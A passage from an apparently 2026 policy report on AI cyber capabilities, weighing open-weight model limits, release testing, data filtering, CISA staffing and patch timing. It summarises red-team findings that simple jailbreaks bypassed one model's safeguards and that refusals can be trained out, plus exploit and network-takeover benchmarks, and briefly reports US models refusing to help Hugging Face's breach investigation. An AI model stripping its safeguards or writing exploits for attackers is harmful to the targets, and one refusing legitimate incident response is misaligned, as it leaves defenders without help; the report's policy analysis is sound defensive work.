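A US testing law would not bind a Chinese developer that releases its model from China. The five senators fear that unpredictable restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models, and note that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. The rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. Still, a bank that has lost access to a model without notice has good reason to keep a second supplier.

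The downside of reviewing a model before release depends on how long the review delays it. If the best Chinese model were six months behind the best US model, a 30-day review would use up about a sixth of the US lead, and a six-month licensing process would use up all of it. Developers could shorten the delay by running the review alongside their own final checks. A short, predictable review is therefore worth the delay for a model that finds flaws much better than anything already available, but for a model that only matches what attackers can already download, the same delay would mostly hold up defenders.

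## Limiting the cyber abilities of open-weight models

Pre-release reviews and customer checks work only while a developer keeps its model on its own servers. An open-weight developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The administration's voluntary testing framework reportedly covers only closed models. The most capable open-weight models come from China, where a US testing law would not apply.

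### What the developer gives up

When a criminal asks a hosted model to write an exploit for a hospital's remote-access program, the developer's filters may block the request. If they miss it, staff may notice the attack later, close the account and warn the hospital, as Anthropic did for the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign. But if the criminal runs a downloaded model on his own machine, the developer has no account to close and no logs to give investigators. The developer can publish a safer version, but the criminal can keep using the old one.

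A published model may still refuse harmful requests, because developers train refusals into the weights. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. The refusals are also often weak to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques that failed against Claude got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber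 Capabilities* (2026).

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can still publish it later. This is a good reason to test a model before publishing it, but it doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because defenders lose something during every month of delay.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

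The gap seems to be wider on cyber tasks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June model, matched a Claude model from February in cyber abilities. AISI found the same on 70 short tasks, but it measured a gap of almost seven months on simulated networks, which require a model to sustain a long attack. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model, using a combined index from the research group Epoch AI.

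| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For cyber tasks, a gap of four to seven months is a reasonable planning assumption, but one strong open-weight release could shorten it.

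GLM-5.3 shows how quickly that can happen. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models build exploits for 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3, from July, at 32%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Baptista and Chen write that in August Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos Preview, the model that caused so much alarm in April, had scored 57.2%. The GLM-5.3 score is self-reported, but Fasano and colleagues note that in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

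Long attacks remain harder for these models. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Kimi K3 finished the UK institute's 32-step takeover of an undefended network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

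The gap gives defenders time to prepare. Organisations take a median of 43 days to finish patching, so four months is enough for most of them if the patch already exists. It is too short to patch many phones, and it doesn't help with flaws that maintainers haven't fixed.

Turning a public security fix into an attack takes less ability than finding a new flaw. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can be visible there before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. Software makers can reduce this danger by releasing the update as soon as the fix becomes visible, whether or not open-weight models are limited.

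### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried to publish a strong general model with weaker hacking skills. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights twelve days later. The company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used in the middle of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

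It then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections against exploits switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
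| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores from Moonshot's own test. Without the cuts, the model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement therefore came from something Moonshot kept, probably general skill at programming and at working through long problems. A model that can follow a program's use of memory well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it.

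The effect may be smaller still for a patient attacker. The released model failed on 19% of tasks after three attempts. If a second set of three attempts were independent of the first, it would fail on about 4% (0.19²) after six, a lower failure rate than the unfiltered model's after three. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model will fail some tasks however often it tries, but extra attempts are cheap. By AISI's figures, one full attempt at its 32-step attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. Filtering of this kind makes attacks somewhat more expensive but prevents few of them.

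Attackers can also switch to another developer's model unless all the strongest open-weight developers filter. According to Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's model was better at writing exploits than the one whose cyber abilities Moonshot had limited.

Moonshot defends releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it doesn't want open-weight models to push the limits of AI hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. The principle is sensible, but only tests by outsiders can confirm that Moonshot followed it. No government test of the model's hacking ability appears to be public.

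### Would better filtering last?

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot's data filtering came too late to remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start of training might work better, and there is good evidence that it does in biology.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied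 after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in its prompt.

There seems to be no comparable public result for hacking, and the biology result probably won't carry over fully. A model can write essays or software without specialised knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but hacking draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to master. An AI agent can also look up security manuals and descriptions of old flaws, which are widely available online. In addition, the models in *Deep Ignorance* were tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters.

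Filtering also hurts defenders, because models learn from the same material how to recognise attacks and repair the flaws behind them. Moonshot published how the cuts affected exploit writing, and their effect on patching would be equally useful to know. CAISI could measure both effects by funding several medium-sized models, identical except for their security data, and testing how well each attacks and repairs, and how much retraining restores the lost ability.

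### Who gains from open weights

Open-weight models benefit defenders. A hospital investigating a break-in may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn overnight in June, which can't happen to a model the hospital has already downloaded. A security firm can also adapt an open-weight model to unusual equipment such as water controllers. During the July breach, Hugging Face used a Chinese model because American ones refused to help with its investigation.

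Open-weight models are also cheap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals, and that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as those rivals at investigating attacks and identifying flaws. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model's price at 60% of the leading closed model's. Mozilla has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open software, but the two estimates are similar. Competition from free models also limits what closed developers can charge. Safety researchers also need model weights, and AISI uses them in some of its work.

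Open-weight models give attackers the same advantages as defenders. Criminals value privacy as much as hospitals do, and have more reason to fear that a developer will close their accounts. They also need less help, because they can succeed with one working exploit, while a hospital has to install every important patch. Most small organisations would need a security firm or shared team to run a downloaded model for them, so they benefit less directly than others.

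Restricting American open-weight models would matter only if they were better at hacking than the Chinese ones already available. China has strong models of its own, so withholding American weights would hardly slow its spies. Iran, North Korea and ordinary criminal groups depend more on models that others publish, but they can download Chinese ones.

So far there is little sign of a surge in the number of flaws under attack. Mosk's figures for the Glasswing firms' products stayed about level until late October, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but two months is too short to settle the question. In November, Senators Cantwell and Rounds wrote that people were widely using Chinese-developed models for harmful purposes. Greig and Smalley add that the FBI had warned days earlier about a Chinese tool that automates much of an intrusion and had been used in dozens of attacks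 in Japan, South Korea and the United States. The tool may not run on an open-weight model, so the warning is better evidence of automation than of harm from published weights.

### What each measure could reach

The options differ most in whether they affect Chinese developers at all.

| Option | Legal basis | Reach over Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Agencies' existing research powers | Full, since officials can download the models |
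| Tests before release | New statute | None if they publish from abroad |
| Required delay | New statute | None, though some delay by choice |
| Duty to filter training data | New statute | None, though Moonshot filtered by choice |
| Rules for hosts and cloud providers | Emergency economic powers for foreign customers; new statute for others | Indirect, through US websites and data centres |
| Ban on use in government | Procurement law | Ends federal use of their models |
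| Wider ban | Commerce Department powers over foreign technology, or new statute | Ends lawful US use |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Slows training by limiting chips |
| American alternative | Money from Congress | Competes for their users |

### Watching and testing

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which President Biden had requested, recommended collecting evidence, deciding what results would be alarming, and keeping the ability to act on them. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

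Marginal risk is still the right test, but the evidence has changed since 2024. An open-weight model can now occasionally take over a simulated company network on its own. The government has collected such evidence fairly well. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched it as a hosted service and four days before its weights were due. Monitoring of this kind needs no cooperation from Beijing. Staff are the main expense, since ten runs of the 32-step attack, at $46 an attempt, would cost less than $500 in computing.

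Officials haven't said what monitoring result would make them act. CAISI should publish a threshold in advance, such as an open-weight model regularly taking over a network that people are defending. Without one, officials could keep monitoring and put off the decision until after a model that should have prompted it has been released.

Congress would have to pass a law to make testing compulsory. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A test of an open-weight model has to measure what the model can do after someone has tried to make it more dangerous, because users may be able to remove its refusals. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing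 its gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained a copy to be as good at hacking as possible and found that the copy was still less capable than one of the company's existing closed models.

US developers should have to run that kind of test, and have officials check the result, before publishing a model that is clearly better at hacking than any already available for download. Testing models below that level would delay American developers without protecting anyone. The rule would not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model above that level, but it would stop an American company from doing so carelessly.

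### Delaying the weights

At least one Chinese developer has already delayed a release voluntarily. Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them almost without conditions. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, but a company can enforce such limits only on its own service.

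Delaying the release of a model's weights by two weeks would allow time to write many patches but not to install them. The median times for releasing a patch and for installing it add up to 52 days, so a delay of 60 to 90 days would give about half of organisations time to finish patching. During that period the developer could sell the model as a hosted service, with accounts and monitoring, and give defenders early access.

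No federal bill seems to set such a delay. If Congress writes one, the delay should apply only to models that pass the same relative test, and should end early if a rival publishes an equally capable model. Otherwise an American developer could have to withhold a model for 90 days when attackers already have an equally capable one. A voluntary agreement among the leading open-weight developers would cover more developers than a US law, and Z.ai's and Moonshot's conduct suggests that such an agreement might be possible.

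### A duty to filter

The main argument for requiring developers to remove hacking material from training data is that filtering, unlike monitoring, still affects the model after release. No prominent federal bill seems to require such filtering. The Moonshot figures offer little support for a mandate, since the filtered model still solved four fifths of the tasks. Regulators would also have to decide whether a university course on software security counts as hacking material.

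Disclosure would be easier to justify. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison Moonshot made, with and without the data. Congress or CAISI could ask every US developer of a leading open-weight model for that comparison and the results of a retraining test. Developers who found a method that worked would then have an easy way to prove that it does.

### Hosts and cloud providers

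Running a large model takes many chips, which gives the government some leverage after release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200s, a common data-centre chip that holds 141 gigabytes. Few criminals own that much equipment, and many would have to rent it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fit on three such chips, so an attacker could run it on a single server in an office.

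In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal was based on a 2021 executive order that President Trump issued under emergency economic powers, and Commerce hadn't finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. The rule would have let investigators trace some attacks run from rented American machines, but criminals could have evaded it by using false identity documents, hacked accounts or foreign providers.

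Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power are worth having, because they restore a little of the accountability that is lost when people can use a model without an account with its developer. Cloud providers that offer an open-weight model as a ready-made service can also monitor it for misuse, as developers of closed models do. Providers shouldn't have to inspect the work of customers who rent only the hardware, since privacy is one of the main reasons a hospital would choose an open-weight model.

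Rules for websites that host weights would be less effective. Hugging Face is an American company, and Congress could require it to remove a model. But thousands of people might have copies by the time it was removed, and mirrors abroad would still offer the file. A short hold on new uploads above a threshold would help only if the developer hadn't already published the weights elsewhere.

### Banning Chinese models

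Bans on Chinese models often stem from two different worries, that a model might leak federal data or write code with deliberate weaknesses, and that criminals will use it to attack Americans. A ban on government use helps with the first worry but does not stop criminals from using the model.

In the defence law for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would place similar restrictions on civilian agencies. A federal council would list AI systems from countries such as China and Russia, and agencies could use the listed systems only under exceptions, such as for research and testing.

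A ban on government use is reasonable for hosted Chinese AI services, which can send an agency's data to China. The case is weaker for downloaded weights running on a machine with no internet connection, because they can't send data out, though they could still produce flawed code. Agencies should keep an exception for security teams, who may need to run the model an attacker used to understand an intrusion.

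A wider ban could rest on the Commerce Department's power to prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to stop US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But the emergency law behind this power exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. No court seems to have decided whether model weights qualify. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, such as a bill Hawley introduced in January 2025 that would have banned imports of AI technology from China. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

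That was the right decision. A ban on Chinese models won't deter criminals who are already breaking hacking laws. It would mostly affect companies that use the models because they are cheap or private, including some that defend against cyberattacks. It would also push those companies towards American closed models or Ergo, which was about three months behind the leading Chinese model on Raschka's index.

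### Export controls

Export controls can apply to weights or to chips. Controls on weights can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model, and they are hard to apply to published weights because the Commerce Department's rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models but exempted open ones. Commerce announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

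Controls on advanced chips are the only measure here that affects Chinese developers before they release a model. They raise the cost of training, and so may preserve some of the gap that defenders need. But they slow medical and educational uses as much as hacking, and some banned chips still get through. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. Developers can also reduce training costs by copying other models. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by collecting answers from American closed models. Z.ai didn't respond when Axios asked. If the suspicion is right, American developers could protect part of their lead by detecting such copying, without new chip controls.

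### An American alternative

The government can also give defenders a better choice of open-weight models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open-weight models, and the following month the National Science Foundation put $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, into open models for science, which the Seattle nonprofit Ai2 is to build. Although the programme isn't about cybersecurity, it shows how public support could work.

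A publicly backed model for defenders could specialise in reading logs, explaining alerts and preparing patches. A hospital could run it without sending data to a Chinese or American company. It should be small enough for ordinary servers, because a utility's security firm can't easily run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Filtering might be more useful for this model, since it would only need to do a few defensive jobs well.

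Such a model would not reduce attackers' capabilities, and a company might have built it anyway. Amazon, for example, published Ergo on 1 December. Public money should therefore pay for things that companies have little reason to provide, such as years of updates, training data from industrial equipment and independent tests of whether the model helps attackers. If CAISI found that the model helped attackers, the developer could offer that version only through a hosted service for verified defenders.

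### Are model weights speech?

A law that restricts publication may violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the code was speech and that the licence requirement unlawfully restrained its publication. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

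Weights are harder to classify as speech. People don't read them to learn what their author thinks, and a file that carries out an attack looks more like a tool than an essay. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program that unlocked DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did. However, researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and no appeals court seems to have ruled on whether that makes publishing them speech.

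A permit requirement before publication is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because courts are especially suspicious of restraints on speech before it occurs. A requirement to filter training data could also face a strong challenge, because it would dictate what a developer may train a model on. Identity checks at cloud providers are much safer because they regulate the rental of computers. Rules about which software the government itself uses are also much safer.

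A ban on Chinese models would raise a separate problem because Americans can have a First Amendment right to receive foreign speech, even though a Chinese company publishing from abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own. The Supreme Court recognized this right to receive speech in 1965, in a case about political mail. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the US market, largely because the app collected so much data about Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on a hosted Chinese chatbot better than a ban on a downloaded model file, which sends nothing back to China. A law requiring testing or a delay before release would have the best chance of surviving in court if it covered only models above a measured level of hacking ability, set a short time limit and let developers appeal quickly to a judge.

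## Staffing, paying for and measuring the response

Even if courts uphold a testing law, people will be needed to run the tests. Most of the other measures, such as incident reports and help for water utilities, would add to the work of CISA, which lost about a third of its staff between September 2024 and March 2026.

### CISA after the cuts

The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) reports the agency's staffing and funding. Federal fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

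| | Before the cuts | 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in post | 3,395 (September 2024) | 2,285 (March) | – |
| Funded posts | 3,732 (fiscal 2025) | Not yet final | 2,865 |
| Funding | $2.873 billion (fiscal 2025) | $2.605 billion | $2.487 billion |

CISA's staff fell by 33% but its funding by only 9%, so it lacks people more than money. It officially still had 3,178 employees in September 2025, although an employee had already told Cybersecurity Dive that only about 2,200 remained. The counts probably differ because people who had accepted buyouts stayed on the payroll for some months after they stopped working.

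The size of the cut proposed for 2027 depends on the starting point and on whether transfers are counted. Headlines reported a cut of $707 million. AFCEA, an association of defence technology professionals, put the net reduction at about $385 million after transfers. But the White House made its request before Congress settled the 2026 budget, and the request is only $118 million below what Congress then provided for 2026.

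The administration says it wants CISA to concentrate on core cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026). Politics also played a part. A source told Axios, in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), that the president associates CISA with a former director's claims about the security of the 2020 election.

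Cybersecurity Dive found that the request would cut direct help for infrastructure operators. A return to core work doesn't explain those cuts, though it would explain closing the 14-person election security team. CISA would carry out 60% fewer penetration tests, in which its staff try to break into an operator's systems with permission. Cutting these roughly 240 tests would save $19.3 million, or about $80,000 each. The agency would also lose 71 field advisers but gain 53 state coordinators, most of them junior.

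CISA has started hiring again. In September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance, and the agency was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all 250 joined and nobody left, CISA would have about 2,535 employees, 860 fewer than in September 2024. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has said that rebuilding will take a year or more after the Senate confirms a new director, and in September the agency still had only an acting director.

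New recruits also won't immediately replace the people who left. Those people include David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations of impending ransomware attacks (Greig (2026), *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In August a group of House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's services, because "little is known" about the effects (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026)).

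### What the new duties would add

There seems to be no public estimate of how many people each new duty would need, so the table below gives a rough one. It assumes an employee works 1,800 hours a year, and it uses report and flaw counts from CISA, Anthropic and VulnCheck where they exist. The hours per task, the number of reports from developers and the size of the testing teams are guesses.

| Duty | Assumed workload | Full-time staff |
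|---|---|---|
| Reading victims' reports under CIRCIA | 26,000 a year, four hours each | 58 |
| Handling AI developers' reports | 100 a year, 40 hours each | 2 |
| Receiving software makers' reports of exploited flaws | 230 a year, with someone always on duty | 5 |
| Checking AI-found flaws sent to Gold Eagle | 21 a day, eight hours each | 34 |
| Visiting small water systems | 45,000 over five years | 100 |
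| Testing models before release | Two teams of ten | 20 |

The total is 219 people, who would cost about $44 million a year at $200,000 each, less than 2% of CISA's 2026 funding. CAISI and the NSA would do the model testing, and Treasury and CERT/CC would share the work on AI-found flaws, but CISA could still have to fill up to 199 of the posts. That is about four fifths of the 250 recruits, whom CISA needs for its existing work.

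The estimate is probably low. If reading each victim's report took ten hours, CISA would need 144 people to do it. In 2024 the agency estimated that each report would cost it $5,700. That would pay for about 51 hours of an employee's time, though the money also has to cover computer systems.

Congress should therefore provide positions and money in the same bill that gives CISA a new duty. Otherwise CISA will have to take people from existing work, and the easiest work to postpone is work without a legal deadline, such as calling a utility about an exposed controller. CISA should assign new analysts to the reporting rule first, because companies will have to pay to comply with it whether or not anyone reads their reports.

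Funding lapses also keep CISA from making full use of the staff it has. In February 2026, Madhu Gottumukkala, then its acting director, told Congress that during a shutdown the agency would stop planning, writing security guidance and developing new technical tools, and would fall behind on security assessments (Gottumukkala 2026). Three days later, the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed for nearly eleven weeks.

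### What Congress can still pass

On 30 November Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left, with a defence bill, a farm bill and nominations waiting, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). Bills that have not passed both chambers when the new Congress begins on 3 January will expire and have to be reintroduced. The proposals for mandatory model testing, developers' incident reports and the $100 million pilot for infrastructure operators will almost certainly expire. Senator Mark Warner's bill to make CISA update its long-outdated cybersecurity plans for each infrastructure sector probably will too (Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026)).

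Two bills could still carry cyber measures. One is a stopgap funding bill, due by 11 December, which could extend the 2015 information-sharing law for a few months. Trapnell reports that the White House has suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. Stopgaps usually keep spending at existing levels and forbid new programmes, so this one would protect CISA from the proposed cut but wouldn't pay for new duties.

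The House version of the annual defence bill already contains a nine-year extension of the information-sharing law. The bill could also write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law, and in June lawmakers planned an amendment to do this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). The amendment would make another last-minute scare over the programme's contract less likely.

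The parties' priorities for 2027 overlap more than their arguments about CISA suggest.

| Issue | Incoming Democratic majorities | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Closer oversight; no further cuts | House bill gives it $2.4 billion; the administration wants a narrower mission |
| Information-sharing law | Maggie Hassan supports ten years without changes | The House voted to extend it to 2035; Rand Paul wants limits on the agency first |
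| Local cyber grants | Revive them and do more for water utilities | The House passed a renewal to 2033 |
| AI developers | Several bills on reporting and testing | Divided between new duties and existing law |

CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* describes the dispute over the House funding bill, which the appropriations committee approved 34 to 27 in June. But Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, joined James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, in calling for Congress to restore and expand CISA, MeriTalk reported.

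Experts told Geller that Democrats will probably examine CISA more closely, speed up work on AI security and revive the grants for local utilities. Geller also writes that Republicans have largely ignored these subjects, which is fair about oversight of CISA but not about the grants. In 2025 the Republican staff director of the House cybersecurity subcommittee said on HSDF The Podcast that the grants and the information-sharing law were priorities, and the House later voted to renew both.

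Democrats will be able to call hearings, issue subpoenas and bargain over spending without Republican help, but they will need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature to pass most laws. The information-sharing law and the grants are therefore the most likely to pass early in 2027, and money for CISA could follow in a spending deal. New duties for AI developers will take longer, unless another serious break-in changes Republicans' minds.

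### Comparing the measures on one invented flaw

Officials have too few people to carry out every measure at once, so they need a way to compare the measures. In a hypothetical case, the maker of pump-control software learns of a flaw on day 0. Attackers have an exploit on day 2, a patch exists on day 10, and a water utility installs it on day 40. The exposure window, from exploit to installation, is 38 days.

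| Change | Exploit | Patch | Installation | Exposure window | Part of the window after the patch is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 2 | Day 10 | Day 40 | 38 days | 30 days |
| The maker releases the patch on day 2 | Day 2 | Day 2 | Day 32 | 30 days | 30 days |
| The utility installs the patch in 7 days | Day 2 | Day 10 | Day 17 | 15 days | 7 days |
| Attackers get the exploit 10 days later | Day 12 | Day 10 | Day 40 | 28 days | 28 days |
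| The first victim reports the attack | Day 2 | Day 10 | Day 40 | 38 days for that victim | 30 days |

Faster installation helps this utility most because installation takes the most time. The median times for real flaws support the same conclusion. The last column gives another reason, since attacks often multiply once a flaw is public. A faster patch removes eight days when few attackers know about the flaw, but it doesn't shorten the more dangerous 30 days after the flaw becomes public.

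The ranking can change when many utilities use the same program. If 10,000 do, releasing a patch eight days sooner saves a total of 80,000 days of exposure. Helping one utility install it in a week saves 23 days, so the government would have to help about 3,500 utilities to match the faster patch. Delaying attackers by 10 days would save 100,000 days, but only if they depended on a model that the government or its developer could withhold and couldn't download an equally capable one.

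The measures also work well together. With the faster patch and installation, the utility would finish patching on day 9. If attackers also got the exploit ten days later, on day 12, the utility would have finished three days before them.

Reporting may greatly shorten the next utility's window, though not the first victim's. Suppose attackers enter the first utility on day 5, its staff notice on day 6 and they report on day 9. CISA sends a warning on day 10, and a second utility switches off the vulnerable feature the next day. Its window is nine days, even if it doesn't install the patch until day 40. If the first utility takes three weeks to notice the intruder, the warning comes on day 30 and the second utility's window is 29 days. The benefit disappears if the second utility can't run without the feature.

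### When attackers know first

The order changes if attackers have an exploit before anyone else knows of the flaw. If they get it 60 days before the maker learns of the flaw, and everything else stays the same, the window is 100 days. Releasing the patch on day 2 cuts it to 92 days, delaying the attackers by ten days cuts it to 90, and installing the patch in a week cuts it to 77. If the maker learns of the flaw on the day attackers get their exploit, the window is 40 days.

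Finding the flaw sooner now helps more than anything done after its discovery, which favours giving defenders early access to capable models. Reporting also becomes more important. If a victim's report revealed the flaw 30 days sooner, the window would be 70 days, shorter than with fast installation. But the victim would have to notice an attack that used an unknown flaw and keep enough evidence to show how the intruder got in. A large bank might manage this, but a utility with one employee probably wouldn't.

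Small utilities should still put installing patches first in most cases, because spies tend to save secret exploits for valuable targets, and ordinary criminals attack after a flaw is made public. The main exception is equipment that attackers can enter without an exploit, such as the water controllers they reached in July, because faster patching doesn't protect it.

### Measures of success

Congress will need evidence that a policy works before it pays for more of it. Each of the metrics below could be misleading, and the government has little public data for most of them.

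| Policy | Measure | How it could mislead | Data now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' reports | Share that led to a warning, and hours until CISA sent it | CISA could send many trivial warnings | Voluntary reports only |
| AI developers' reports | Share of break-ins that the developer found before the victim did | A developer that finds nothing has nothing to count | Companies' own disclosures |
| Voluntary sharing | Share of indicators that blocked an attack | Equipment may count harmless traffic as an attack | Number of indicators, but not their effect |
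| Disclosure and repair | Share of reported serious flaws patched within 90 days | Finders could report only easy ones | Anthropic's dashboard; little from other finders |
| Orders to agencies | Share of urgent flaws fixed on time | Agencies could misclassify machines as less exposed | Federal monitoring, with few public results |
| Help for small utilities | Time to install patches; number of exposed controllers | Utilities that volunteer may be better run | CISA's scans of those that sign up |
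| Early access for defenders | Serious flaws fixed before a model's public release | A large total may include flaws nobody would attack | Some companies' figures |
| Limits on open-weight models | Months by which they trail closed models on cyber tests | Tests may miss what attackers actually do | Tests by CAISI and its UK counterpart |

The average time to install a patch can mislead, because it normally leaves out organisations that never install it. Suppose ten utilities need a patch. Six install it on the fifth day and four never do, so the average is five days. The next year, the same six install a similar patch on the fifth day, and a technician persuades two of the other four to install it on day 60. The average rises to about 19 days, although fewer utilities remain exposed. A better measure is the share of *all* utilities still exposed after 30 and 90 days. In this example, the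 share exposed after 90 days falls from 40% to 20%.

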